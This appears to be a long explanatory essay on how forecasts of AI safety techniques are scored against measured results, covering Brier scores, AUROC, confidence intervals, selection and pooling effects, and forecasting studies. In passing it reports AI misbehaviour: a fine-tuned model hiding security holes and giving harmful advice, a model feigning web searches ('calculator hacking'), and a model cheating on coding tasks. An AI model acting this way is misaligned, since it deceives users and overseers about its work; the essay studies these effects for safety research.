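# Testing forecasts of how well AI safety techniques will work against measured results

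## What is forecast, and how a forecast is scored

An AI safety technique is a method for making an AI system fail or cause harm less often, such as a training method, a filter on the training data or a detector that checks the system's output. Researchers form views on which techniques will work long before anyone has measured them, because they have to decide what to build and test first. Most of these views stay informal, but a view becomes a forecast when someone records it before they could know the result. A later measurement, called the outcome, then shows how good the forecast was. Weather services have argued about how to score forecasts since the nineteenth century, and AI researchers have borrowed most of their scoring methods from them. The practice is new in AI safety, where most of the direct evidence dates from 2025 and 2026. Much of that evidence concerns related questions,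 such as whether a given dataset will make a model misbehave.

### From a claim to a testable forecast

The claim "this training method will halve the rate of deceptive answers" is too vague to score as right or wrong. The method may exist in several versions. The model is unspecified, and a method that works on a small model may do little on a large one. Measuring the rate of deceptive answers requires a set of questions and a human or machine grader to sort the replies. Without a date, the forecaster can always wait for a better result. It is also unclear whether a drop from 8 percent to 4.3 percent would count as halving.

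That last gap can be filled by a resolution rule, which specifies in advance which measurement decides whether the forecast was right. A testable version might be that by 1 March, model X trained with version 2 of the method will give deceptive answers to no more than half as many of these 500 questions as model X without it, as counted by grader G. If the model trained with the method gives deceptive answers 4.3 percent of the time, the forecast is wrong.

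A real scoring rule can take much more work to apply. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) forecast failures rather than the success of a safety technique. They predict whether fine-tuning a model (training it further on a small dataset) will make a particular failure, such as sycophancy or deception, clearly more common. They ask the model 200 multiple-choice questions, 20 times each, before and after the fine-tuning, and count how often it picks the one bad answer out of four. The failure has "emerged" only if the increase is statistically significant and also exceeds the drift that the same model shows after training on harmless data. They add the second condition because, with 200 paired questions, a shift of about half a percentage point can already look significant. Multiple-choice answers are also only a proxy (a stand-in measure) for how the model behaves in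 open conversation, so a forecast can be scored as correct even if it is wrong about that behaviour.

The timing of a forecast also affects how strong a test it is. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues predicted how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 would misbehave in use. Their method, deployment simulation, gives an unreleased model the openings of real past conversations and counts the bad replies. They froze the categories of misbehaviour and the grading instructions, and later ran the same measurement on real traffic. But the final predictions included a change to the procedure that the team made after GPT-5.4 had come out. This makes them an outcome-blinded forecast, meaning that the team froze it before looking at the results, though the results may already have existed. Blinding rules out fitting the forecast to the answer, which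 is the main worry, but an outcome-blinded forecast is still a little weaker than one made before the event.

### Probability, size and ranking

The claim about deceptive answers can be turned into three kinds of forecast. "There is a 70 percent chance that the method at least halves the rate" is a probability. "The method will cut the rate by 50 percent" is a size. "The method will cut the rate by more than its rival does" is a ranking. Forecast sizes for two techniques also give their ranking, but a ranking alone doesn't show how large either effect is, so the better technique may still be useless.

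Chen and colleagues ask for probabilities, while Williams and colleagues ask for sizes. The clearest example of forecasting rankings is *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025), which takes pairs of ideas from AI papers and asks which performed better. The ideas come from machine learning in general, with alignment as one topic among several. An idea counts as better if it wins on most of the benchmarks (standard tests), however small the margins. When the team's annotators checked the automatically extracted labels, the most common error they found was a reversed win condition. For example, a high attack success rate is a good result in a paper on attacks but a bad one in a paper on defences. Over four rounds of checking, the share of wrong labels fell from 11 percent to 2.5 percent. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success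 Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) takes its outcomes from public leaderboards instead, and may inherit any errors in them.

It also matters who makes the forecast. Wen and colleagues tested 25 researchers, individually and in voting panels of five, and compared them with language models. Chen and colleagues also tested language models, but their best forecaster is a logistic regression, a fitted formula that computes a probability from four numbers: how often the failure emerged in earlier training runs, the model's own failure rate before fine-tuning, and two ratings of how strongly and how broadly the data pushes towards misbehaviour. A good score for such a formula is not evidence that researchers have good judgement, or vice versa. Language models may also have read the answer during their own training, so Wen and colleagues tested only on pairs in which at least one idea appeared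 after the model's knowledge cut-off.

### Scoring a probability

The usual measure for probabilities is the Brier score. Take the forecast probability p, subtract the result y (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), square the difference, and average over all N forecasts:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the technique works and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it fails. A forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way.

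Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that a weather forecaster could not play. Suppose a researcher believes that a technique has a 70 percent chance of working. Reporting 0.7 gives an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Claiming certainty gives 0.30, so bluster costs more than honesty. Statisticians call a score with this property "proper", and Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, review many others. (Brier's own version adds up the errors for "rain" and "no rain" and so runs from 0 to 2, twice the modern figure.)

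In an invented example, a researcher gives four techniques probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 of halving a failure rate. The first and third succeed, and the others fail. The Brier score is (0.01 + 0.36 + 0.36 + 0.04) / 4 ≈ 0.19.

Forecasts are calibrated when their stated probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur. Here the average forecast is 0.525 and half of the techniques worked, a gap of 2.5 percentage points. Testing calibration properly means grouping forecasts by probability and checking whether, for example, about 80 percent of the outcomes rated at 80 percent occurred, which takes far more than four cases.

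Discrimination is the ability to rank successes above failures. It is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC equals the share of all pairs of one success and one failure in which the success had the higher forecast, with ties counting as half. With successes forecast at 0.9 and 0.4 and failures at 0.6 and 0.2, the success has the higher forecast in every pair except 0.4 against 0.6, so AUROC is 3/4 = 0.75. Random forecasts score 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking scores 1. Prati and Johari (2026), in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, classify AUROC as a measure of ranking and keep "discrimination" for measures of yes-or-no decisions, while meteorologists use the word as it is used here.

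Halving all four probabilities, to 0.45, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, keeps their order the same, so AUROC stays at 0.75. The Brier score rises to 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 0.5 each time.

A forecast's score must be compared with the score of a baseline, which is a simple forecast that takes no insight, such as "no change" or the past average. A useful forecast must beat the baseline. In Brier's worked example, it rained on 3 occasions out of 10, and the forecaster scored 0.19 on Brier's scale. Answering "30 percent" every time would have scored 0.42. The improvement, which meteorologists call skill, is 1 − 0.19/0.42 = 0.55. Baselines matter most for rare events, as the forecast-verification guide of CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, points out. If a failure occurs in 1 percent of cases, a forecaster who always answers "never" gets a Brier score of 0.01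 without any understanding of the failure.

The baseline also explains an odd pair of results in Chen and colleagues. About 22 percent of their 426 test cases were failures that emerged, so a forecaster who answered "22 percent" each time would score about 0.22 × 0.78 = 0.17. The fitted formula scored 0.134, with an AUROC of 0.801. The language model GPT-5.6 Sol, with the same four numbers in its prompt, reached an AUROC of 0.785 but a Brier score of 0.206. It ranked the cases almost as well as the formula did and still lost to the constant answer. (In fairness, the constant answer needs the 22 percent in advance.) An identity due to the meteorologist Allan Murphy, which Prati and Johari restate, shows where the loss arises:

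Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Uncertainty is 0.17, the score for the constant answer. Resolution is the credit a forecaster gets for sorting cases into groups with different outcomes. Calibration error can be larger than that credit.

### Scoring a size

For forecasts of size, the simplest measure is the mean absolute error, the average distance between forecast and outcome. The average of the signed errors is the bias, which shows whether the forecasts are too high or too low overall.

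Many studies report a correlation instead, a number from −1 to 1 for how closely forecasts and outcomes rise and fall together. With f for a forecast, o for its outcome and bars for averages:

r = Σ (f − f̄)(o − ō) / √[Σ (f − f̄)² × Σ (o − ō)²]

Correlation ignores errors of level and scale because its formula subtracts the averages and divides out the spread. Forecasts of 10, 20 and 30 for outcomes of 1, 2 and 3 have a correlation of exactly 1 but miss by 18 on average. CAWCR's guide gives a less extreme example from real weather, in which ten temperature forecasts have a correlation of 0.914 and a mean absolute error of 2.8 °C. One of them was a forecast of 5 °C for a day that reached −1 °C.

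### Six techniques: an invented example

The following numbers are invented. A researcher forecasts the percentage by which each of six techniques will cut a model's failures, and a team then measures the cuts. The last column gives the error from guessing 20 percent for every technique.

| Technique | Forecast cut (%) | Measured cut (%) | Error of forecast (points) | Error of flat 20% (points) |
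|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| B | 50 | 35 | 15 | 15 |
| C | 40 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| D | 30 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| E | 20 | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| F | 10 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Average | 35 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 10.8 |

The correlation is 1025 / √(1750 × 837.5), or about 0.85. Most people would call that impressive, though with six techniques its confidence interval is wide. But the forecasts miss by 17.5 points on average, compared with 10.8 for the flat guess.

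The researcher ranked the techniques well but predicted the size of their effects poorly. Someone with money to develop two techniques would follow the researcher's advice and pick A and B, the two best. The flat guess could not have helped with that choice. But someone who relied on the forecast that technique A would cut 1,000 failures to 400 would be left with 700.

The researcher's knowledge is still useful. Halving every forecast would reduce the mean error to 5 points, far better than the flat guess, and leave the correlation unchanged. But nobody knew beforehand to halve them, and that correction has to come from a record of earlier forecasts. The choice of baseline also has to come from such a record. A flat guess of 20 percent happens to suit these outcomes, but one of 35 percent would have had a mean error of 17.5 points, the same as the researcher's.

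*Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* tested GPT-4's predictions of 469 effects from 70 survey experiments in the United States. GPT-4 made these predictions by simulating the participants' answers. The predictions correlated strongly with the measured effects but systematically overestimated their size. An earlier working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reported a correlation of 0.85 on nearly the same collection of experiments.

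Williams and colleagues predicted rates of misbehaviour for three AI model releases. Across 60 comparisons, the predicted and observed rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. For GPT-5.4, they also preregistered the hypothesis that their forecasts would beat a forecast of "no change since the last model", but the data did not support it (p = 0.66). Both results can hold because some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others in every release, and a forecast of "no change" also predicts which kinds those are.

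The same test shows why the resolution rule should specify the score. Deployment simulation beat "no change" in 11 of 20 categories, but not on the average score over all 20, which was the registered test. Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper scores can rank two imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so a forecaster who chooses the score after seeing the results can often determine which forecaster wins.

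### What rides on the forecasts

Wen and colleagues want such forecasts to decide which experiments to run first and where to spend money and computing time. A ranking is enough for that. A developer who relies on a safeguard needs to know the size of its effect, because the remaining failures reach users. Release decisions also depend on that size. OpenAI has begun to use deployment simulation in its safety review before release, so estimates of this kind now inform whether and how it releases a model. All of these uses depend on the measurement catching the failures.

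A forecast can also score badly and still be useful for making a decision. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, which advises the World Meteorological Organization, distinguishes a forecast's quality, meaning how well it matches what happened, from its value to the person making the decision. It gives the example of fog at airports, where the consequences of a missed fog are so serious that deliberate over-warning may be justified, even though it worsens the forecaster's squared-error score. The same would apply to a safety team that overstates the chance of a rare and severe failure.

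## How much a comparison of a few techniques can show

Each entry in a record of forecasts about safety techniques needs a prediction written down beforehand and an experiment that settled it. Such records are short, which makes them weak evidence about the forecaster. *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* points out that scores for probability forecasts are meaningful only over many forecasts and outcomes. The same is true of correlations, including the 0.85 in the invented six-technique example.

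### An interval for a correlation

Suppose the six techniques are a random draw from all those the researcher might have judged. Another six would give a different correlation. The statistician Fisher, in *Frequency Distribution of the Values of the Correlation Coefficient in Samples*, worked out how much the correlation r varies from sample to sample. Near 1 the variation is lopsided, because r can fall a long way but has almost no room to rise. The usual remedy, which bears Fisher's name, is to convert r to a scale on which it varies almost symmetrically:

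z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

On Fisher's z scale, the standard error is about 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of cases. A 95 percent interval is therefore z ± 1.96/√(n − 3), and the formula r = (e^(2z) − 1)/(e^(2z) + 1) converts both ends back into correlations.

For the six techniques, r is 0.847 before rounding, so z is 1.244. The standard error is 1/√3, or 0.577, and 1.96 times that is 1.132. The interval on the z scale runs from 0.112 to 2.376, which corresponds to correlations from 0.11 to 0.98. The researcher's ability to tell good techniques from bad ones could therefore be anywhere from barely better than chance to nearly perfect.

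Four more techniques don't help much if the correlation is lower. A correlation of 0.6 over ten techniques has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.89, which includes zero.

The formula assumes that the cases are independent and that forecasts and outcomes together follow a bivariate normal distribution (roughly, a straight-line relationship with bell-shaped scatter). Measured effects of safety techniques may well break the second assumption, since a few techniques might have large effects while most have small ones. If the data are strongly skewed and the true correlation isn't zero, the interval can be badly wrong. The intervals above are probably best read as rough, optimistic estimates.

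### How many techniques would be enough

The same approximation shows how many cases a study needs. Power is the chance that a study detects a correlation that really exists, where "detects" means that the 95 percent interval excludes zero. For 80 percent power, the required number is

n = [(1.96 + 0.84) / z]² + 3

where z is now the converted true correlation and 0.84 is the point below which 80 percent of a normal distribution lies. For a true correlation of 0.5, z is 0.549, and n comes to about 29.

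| True correlation | Independent cases for 80% power | Chance of detection with six cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 85 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 29 | 16% |
| 0.8 | 10 | 48% |

A study of six techniques would usually fail to detect the skill of even a very good forecaster, so a null result is almost no evidence that researchers lack judgement.

Positive results from tiny studies can also mislead by overstating the correlation. With six cases, a positive correlation is statistically significant at the 5% level only if it is above about 0.81. If the true correlation is 0.5, every significant positive result must overstate it by at least 0.3. Readers who hear only about the significant results will think forecasters are much better than they are.

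### Noise in forecasts and outcomes

So far the calculations have taken each forecast and each outcome at face value. But a researcher who forecasts the same technique again a month later, having forgotten the first answer, may give a different number. A team that retrains the same model with a different random seed may measure a different effect. Reliability is the share of the variation between cases that would survive such a repeat. The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out in 1904 what unreliability does to a correlation:

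observed r = true r × √(reliability of forecasts × reliability of outcomes)

With a true correlation of 0.8 and reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.6, the observed correlation is 0.8 × √0.42, or about 0.52. The formula assumes that errors in the forecasts and outcomes are unrelated to each other and to the true values. A grader who overlooks the same things as the forecaster would break this assumption and could raise the observed correlation instead of lowering it.

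Using the formula in reverse to estimate the true correlation mostly magnifies the uncertainty when there are few cases. Dividing the ten-technique interval above by √0.42 stretches it to between −0.07 and 1.38, and no correlation can exceed 1. To judge how closely this researcher's forecasts follow the real effects, it is better to correct only for noise in the outcomes, which comes from the experiment. Noise in the forecasts is part of the forecaster's performance, and it affects anyone who relies on the forecasts. Correcting for outcome noise alone gives 0.52/√0.6, or about 0.67.

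Studies tend to measure only part of the noise. Chen and colleagues, who forecast whether fine-tuning makes a failure more common, checked how stable their outcomes were by simulating fresh sets of answers from the same models. About 2 percent of the labels flipped, or 6 percent among the cases where the failure had emerged. This suggests that they asked enough questions, but the check doesn't measure how much the outcomes would vary if they repeated the fine-tuning.

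### Only the promising techniques get tested

Experiments cost money, so teams mostly test the techniques they expect to work. The forecasts that ever meet an outcome are then bunched at the top of the scale, and a correlation shrinks when its range shrinks. If u is the spread (standard deviation) of the tested forecasts divided by the spread of all forecasts, then

observed r = u·r / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

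Karl Pearson derived this kind of correction in 1903, while studying natural selection. If selection halves the spread of forecasts, u is 0.5, and a correlation of 0.6 appears as 0.3/√0.73, or about 0.35. The formula assumes a straight-line relationship, equal scatter around that line for high and low forecasts, and selection on the forecast alone. The last assumption fails if teams also hide disappointing results, because that selects on outcomes too.

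Noise and a narrow spread of forecasts together lower the observed correlation more than either does alone. If noise makes a forecaster's true correlation of 0.8 appear as 0.52, halving the spread of the forecasts lowers the observed correlation to 0.29. Detecting a correlation of that size with 80 percent power would take about 91 independent cases. The records that laboratories produce in their normal work could easily fail to reveal real skill at judging techniques.

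Picking the techniques with the highest forecasts also makes forecasters look more optimistic than they are. The highest forecasts are high partly because the techniques are good and partly because the forecaster happened to err upward. With a reliability of 0.7, a forecast 20 points above the average would, on average, be only 14 points above it if the forecaster started again from scratch. When the chosen techniques do worse than forecast, part of the shortfall therefore comes from how they were chosen, and a team that lowers all its future forecasts by the full shortfall will overcorrect.

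### Cases that share a model, a dataset or a grader

All of these formulas count independent cases, which are easy to miscount. Putting 10,000 questions to a model trained with one technique measures that technique precisely, but it gives only one case. Asking 25 researchers to forecast six techniques gives 150 forecasts but only six outcomes. If one lenient grader marks all six experiments, the measured reductions may all be too large, making six forecasts look too low because of one mistake.

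The test set of Chen and colleagues has 426 cases, which come from 27 fine-tuning runs. Each run trained one of five models on one of nine datasets, and the team then measured up to 16 types of failure. A dataset that causes one type of failure in a model usually causes several, so the 426 cases provide less evidence than 426 independent cases would.

The usual way to get error bars is the bootstrap, which means drawing 426 cases at random from the 426, allowing repeats, recomputing the score, and doing this many times to see how much the score varies. That gave a range of one standard error either side, from 0.774 to 0.827, around the fitted formula's AUROC of 0.801. But drawing single cases treats 16 results from one run as independent. Resampling by experiment instead means drawing whole runs, each with all its results. To learn how the forecaster would do on new datasets, one should draw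 whole datasets, and there are only nine. The team did redraw the split between training and test material 200 times, and AUROC then ranged from 0.71 to 0.90. That range better shows how much depends on which models and datasets end up in the test, though it isn't an interval for the same number, since the formula is refitted for each split.

The same paper shows this more clearly in its test of data filtering. A language model held long conversations with versions of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on differently filtered data, and a separate call to the same model rated how worrying their behaviour was. Each version had 1,500 conversations, 100 for each of 15 types of failure. When Chen and colleagues resampled by type of failure, the intervals became 2.6 to 3.3 times wider, and none of the fine-tuned versions still differed clearly from the original model.

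A standard formula converts such grouped data into an equivalent number of independent cases:

effective n = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here m is the number of cases per group and ρ is the intraclass correlation, which measures how alike cases from the same group are. The formula is for averages and assumes that all groups are the same size and that cases are equally alike within every group, so it is only a rough guide for a correlation or an AUROC. The width of an interval shrinks with the square root of n, so the widening above means that the 1,500 conversations carried about as much information as 140 to 220 independent ones. With groups of 100, an intraclass correlation of just 0.06 to 0.10 is enough to cause that loss of information.

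### Pooling things that were never alike

A correlation can also be high when forecasts show little skill beyond knowing how groups of cases differ on average. In *Measuring forecast skill*, Hamill and Juras (2006) imagine a planet with two small islands where the weather is random, so a forecaster can know nothing beyond each island's climate. They simulated 40,000 days of random forecasts for each island, drawn from that island's own climate, and scored all of them together on whether the temperature exceeded zero. The forecasts appeared skillful on the standard scores, and more so the further apart the two climates were.

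Suppose the event happens on 90 percent of days on the warm island and 10 percent on the cold one, and the forecaster always forecasts each island's rate. The Brier score is 0.09. Pooled over both islands, the event happens half the time, so a constant forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25, and the forecaster appears to have removed 64 percent of the error. The pooled AUROC is 0.90, but on either island alone it is 0.5, because the forecaster gives every day there the same probability.

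The effect is large in real data too. Hamill and Juras scored 25 winters of rain forecasts for the United States on a scale where random forecasts get 0 and perfect ones get 1. When they pooled every location, the score was about 0.415. When they separately scored six groups of locations with similar climates and averaged the results, it was about 0.28.

Some types of AI misbehaviour are much more common than others. Williams and colleagues used a deployment simulation to forecast misbehaviour rates across three OpenAI releases, and the forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the observed rates. They published the rates for GPT-5.4 in each of 20 categories, which range from 2 to 322 cases per 100,000 replies. On a logarithmic scale, the correlation between forecast and observed rates for GPT-5.4 is 0.88, compared with 0.87 for the "no change" baseline. Nearly all of the forecast's correlation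 therefore comes from knowing which kinds of misbehaviour are common.

Predicting how rates changed from the previous model is a harder test. The correlation between predicted and actual changes is 0.39, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.71. That figure depends heavily on one category, "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted a sharp fall in the rate of this behavior, but the rate tripled. Without that category, the correlation is 0.73. Both the predicted and actual changes are calculated by subtracting the same earlier rate, so noise in that rate also pushes the correlation up. Deployment simulation probably has some ability to predict changes, but twenty categories are too few to show how much.

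One input to Chen and colleagues' fitted formula, the failure's past frequency, has a pooled AUROC of 0.713 on its own, higher than any of the language models that received no such numbers. Within a single type of failure it scores exactly 0.5, because it gives every dataset the same forecast. The full formula still scores about 0.79 within a type of failure, so it helps someone who is choosing between datasets. It is less useful for choosing between models, because three of its four inputs are the same whichever model is being trained, and the fourth, the model's own failure rate before training, is no longer significant once the analysis allows for cases that share a dataset.

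If a record mixes output filters that block most attacks with prompt changes that have little effect, a researcher's forecasts can correlate highly with the measured results just because the researcher knows that filters work better than prompt changes. The correlation doesn't show whether the researcher can pick the better of two filters, which is usually the choice a team has to make.

### Remedies and what they cost

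The cheapest way to get more evidence is to ask for many small forecasts per experiment, such as the effect of a technique on each of ten types of failure, but the returns diminish quickly. With six experiments and an intraclass correlation of 0.3, ten forecasts per experiment provide as much evidence as about 16 independent cases. A hundred per experiment are equivalent to fewer than 20 cases, and 20 is the limit however many forecasts are added. Detecting a correlation of 0.5 takes 29. New experiments add more evidence than new questions about old ones, but they also cost more.

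Paired comparisons make better use of the available cases. Two forecasters judge the same techniques, and the analysis uses only the difference between their errors, so techniques that are hard for everyone to forecast don't obscure which forecaster is better. In the filtering test, where no version differed clearly from the original model, the paired comparison could still show that filtering by forecast did better than deleting half the data at random, but not that it did better than leaving the data alone. Pairing shows which forecaster is better, but both may still forecast poorly.

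Williams and colleagues used a paired test that suits small samples. It takes the difference in score for each category, flips the signs in every possible combination, and counts how often the average is at least as favourable as the real one. The test assumes that the categories are independent and that, if the two methods are equally good, each difference was equally likely to be positive or negative. Six techniques allow 64 combinations, so for a one-sided p-value below 0.05, the real result must be among the three most favourable. In the six-technique example, the flat guess beat the researcher by 6.7 points on average, but 12 of the 64 combinations give an average at least that large (p = 0.19), so the difference could be luck.

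Hierarchical models go further by estimating separate effects for each AI model, dataset and type of failure, using data from the other groups to improve estimates for groups with little data. The idea goes back to the analysis of variance, which Fisher (1925), in *Statistical Methods for Research Workers*, described as separating the variation due to one group of causes from the variation due to others. Chen and colleagues roughly divided the variation in whether failures emerged in this way. The dataset accounted for up to 33 percent, the AI model for 19 percent and the type of failure for 8 percent. The remaining 40 percent came from particular combinations of model and dataset, plus noise. This division can guide spending because it suggests that testing another dataset would be more informative than testing another model. But with only a handful of groups, the data barely determine how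 much groups differ, so the estimates depend heavily on the analyst's assumptions.

Preregistering a score prevents a team from choosing its measure after seeing the results, but it doesn't prevent mistakes in the data. In the registered comparison with "no change", Williams and colleagues miscopied one of the 20 baseline rates as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Correcting it moved the p-value from 0.20 to 0.66 and turned deployment simulation's average lead over "no change" into a deficit. Without that category, the simulation would still be ahead. Registration also commits a team to its choice of score. The score Williams and colleagues chose gives the most weight to common misbehaviour, which may not be the kind that matters most.

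To avoid the pooling problem, Hamill and Juras recommend scoring each group separately and averaging the results, or changing the question so that the event is equally common in every group. For safety techniques, the second option could mean asking whether a filter will do better than the median filter. Both options need enough cases in each group. If a group has only a few, its score is noisy, and a baseline calculated from those same outcomes fits them too well, which makes the forecaster look worse than they are. Hamill and Juras also recommend a simple check before reporting any skill, which is to run the baseline itself through the scoring procedure and confirm that it gets zero.

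Testing some techniques that nobody expects to work, preferably chosen at random, is the only remedy that deals with selection at its source. It restores the full range of forecasts and would catch good ideas that the forecasters had dismissed. But most of these experiments will fail and they use scarce computing time, so a team would have to value the record of forecasts and results for its own sake.

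## Researchers' predictions tested by experiment

Few studies have recorded what AI researchers expected and then compared it with what an experiment found. The best known began when Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues were studying whether language models can describe their own habits. They had fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant writes code with security holes and never mentions them to the user. When they asked this model to rate its own alignment from 0 to 100, it gave itself a low mark. Betley wondered whether the rating was accurate, so he asked the model some unrelated questions. It sometimes chose leading Nazis as dinner guests from history, and sometimes told a bored user to take a lot of sleeping pills. The team used the term "emergent misalignment" for broad misbehaviour that appears after training on narrowly flawed data. Evans told AXRP (2025),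 a podcast about AI safety research, that he was sceptical at first and that no theory had led the team to look for the effect.

### The emergent misalignment survey

Before publishing, the team surveyed researchers who did not know the result. The respondents read a long list of plausible experimental results, including the real ones, and judged how surprising each would be. Evans wrote on Twitter, "Overall, researchers found our results highly surprising". The mentions of Hitler and the hostility to humans surprised them most. Boing Boing's *Emergent misalignment* (2025) reprinted this summary on 26 February 2025, and *On Emergent Misalignment*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes it along with the argument that followed. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, Evans called it "a little survey" and said again that people had not expected the result.

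All of these accounts go back to Evans, the paper's senior author. They describe the respondents only as researchers, apparently in AI safety. They don't give the number of respondents, the selection method, the rating scale or any scores.

The long list was a good idea because a single question about whether insecure code could make a model admire Nazis would have given the answer away. But surprise ratings aren't probabilities, so they can't be used to calculate a Brier score, and they mean little without the ratings of the invented results. If respondents found most of the list surprising, the real results may not have stood out. Respondents may also have found the details more surprising than the effect itself. One commentator whom thezvi quotes was surprised by how far the bad behaviour spread but not that it spread. Another had expected the model to become less capable in general and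 sometimes volunteer to hack things. Separate probabilities for "the model misbehaves outside coding" and "the model praises Hitler" would have shown which part people had failed to foresee.

The survey is most useful for answering claims made in hindsight. After the paper came out, a number of people on Twitter said that everyone had expected the result. Evans could reply that researchers had not expected it when his team asked them. That settles whether the result was obvious, but the survey covers only one finding and its consequences, and that finding is a failure. Researchers who didn't foresee it might still be good at judging which training method will reduce deception.

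The size of the respondents' error is harder to establish, because the effect varies with the questions, the model and the training data. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 6 percent of the time on preregistered questions, and 20 percent of the time on questions chosen because they had produced the behaviour. Evans recalled a figure of perhaps 60 percent for the newer GPT-4.1. Weaker models showed much less of the effect with this dataset. The effect also largely disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class.

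Later work has made the outcome look even less settled. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that the usual misalignment rate depends on the judge, the threshold for counting an answer as misaligned and the choice of questions. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), narrow fine-tuning again caused misalignment, but the effect was highly sensitive to minor properties of the training data. A few good examples seemed to remove the misalignment almost immediately, but the experimenters then found that this result depended largely on the length of the responses. A forecast that "training on insecure code will make a model broadly misaligned" could therefore be right or wrong depending on the model, the dataset and the grader. The respondents did miss a real effect, but the size of their error is unknown.

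### Surprises get published

Evans's team surveyed researchers after it had found a surprising result. A team whose experiment turns out as everyone expected has little reason to run such a survey and even less to publish it, so the published surveys make researchers look worse at forecasting than they are.

Suppose, to invent some numbers, that researchers correctly anticipate 80 of 100 experiments. Teams publish surveys for half of the 20 surprises but for only one in twenty of the 80 expected results. The published record then contains ten failures and four successes, and researchers seem to be right 29 percent of the time. In general,

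observed accuracy = a·p / [a·p + (1 − a)·q]

where a is the true accuracy, p is the chance that a survey gets published when the researchers were right, and q is the chance when they were wrong. Only the ratio of q to p matters. An observed accuracy of 29 percent could mean that researchers really are right 29 percent of the time and that publication is neutral. It could equally mean that they are right 80 percent of the time and that surprises are ten times as likely to get published. More surveys of the same kind would not help to tell these apart.

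Surprising results are more likely to be wrong. Suppose well-calibrated researchers give each of 100 hypotheses a 10 percent chance of being true, so that about ten are true. If experiments detect 80 percent of true effects and produce false positives for 5 percent of the false hypotheses, they will yield 8 real effects and 4.5 spurious ones. More than a third of the surprising results are then false positives, and the researchers who doubted them were right. For hypotheses with a 50 percent chance, only about 6 percent of positive results are false.

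Independent replication would show which surprising results are real, but it may be rare. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) reports a pilot in which a single coder looked for independent verification in alignment papers and found none. The pilot is weak evidence, since the full study requires at least 30 papers and two coders. Emergent misalignment is one finding that has held up. Evans told 80,000 Hours that OpenAI and Anthropic had both since found it in reasoning models, and that Anthropic had seen a similar effect in a realistic training set-up where a model learned to cheat on coding tasks.

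Researchers can avoid this selection by collecting predictions before anyone knows whether the result will be surprising and publishing them either way. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) report in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* that researchers' predictions before six new safety experiments were on average 39.8 percent fully correct, 27.6 percent partly correct and 32.6 percent wrong.

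### Picking the better of two ideas

Another approach is to take many finished experiments and ask people who haven't seen the results to predict them. Wen and colleagues did this when they asked which of two ideas from AI papers had performed better.

For the comparison with humans, the team used 45 pairs from natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, across five topics: long texts, alignment, reasoning, agents and efficient models. A panel of five researchers voted on the pairs in each topic, and 68 percent of the researchers had published on the topic they were judging. Each researcher spent about nine minutes on a pair and gave an answer with a written reason.

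The panels got 22 of the 45 pairs right, about as many as random guessing would. The team's own system got 29. It combined GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on 6,000 earlier pairs, with a search tool that supplied summaries of older papers. Wen and colleagues conclude that it beat the experts "by a large margin" but give no confidence intervals. The intervals in the table come from Wilson's standard formula for a proportion and treat the pairs as independent.

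| Forecaster | Correct | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panels, majority vote | 22 of 45 | 48.9% | 35–63% |
| Best expert in each topic | 27 of 45 | 60.0% | 45–73% |
| Fine-tuned system, same pairs | 29 of 45 | 64.4% | 50–77% |
| Fine-tuned system, unpublished ideas | 21 of 33 | 63.6% | 47–78% |
| Fine-tuned system, full test set | about 1,220 of 1,585 | 77% | 75–79% |

The first and third intervals overlap a good deal, but the experts and the system judged the same pairs, so a paired comparison is the better test. It uses only the pairs that one got right and the other got wrong. Let c be the number of pairs that only the experts got right. The system got seven more pairs right overall, so the number that only the system got right is c + 7. If the two were equally good, each pair in the comparison would be equally likely to favor either one.

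Wen and colleagues do not publish c, but the totals limit it to between 0 and 16, and it is easy to work out what each value would imply:

| Experts right, system wrong (c) | Disputed pairs | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 0.016 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.039 |
| 2 | 11 | 0.065 |
| 8 | 23 | 0.21 |
| 16 | 39 | 0.34 |

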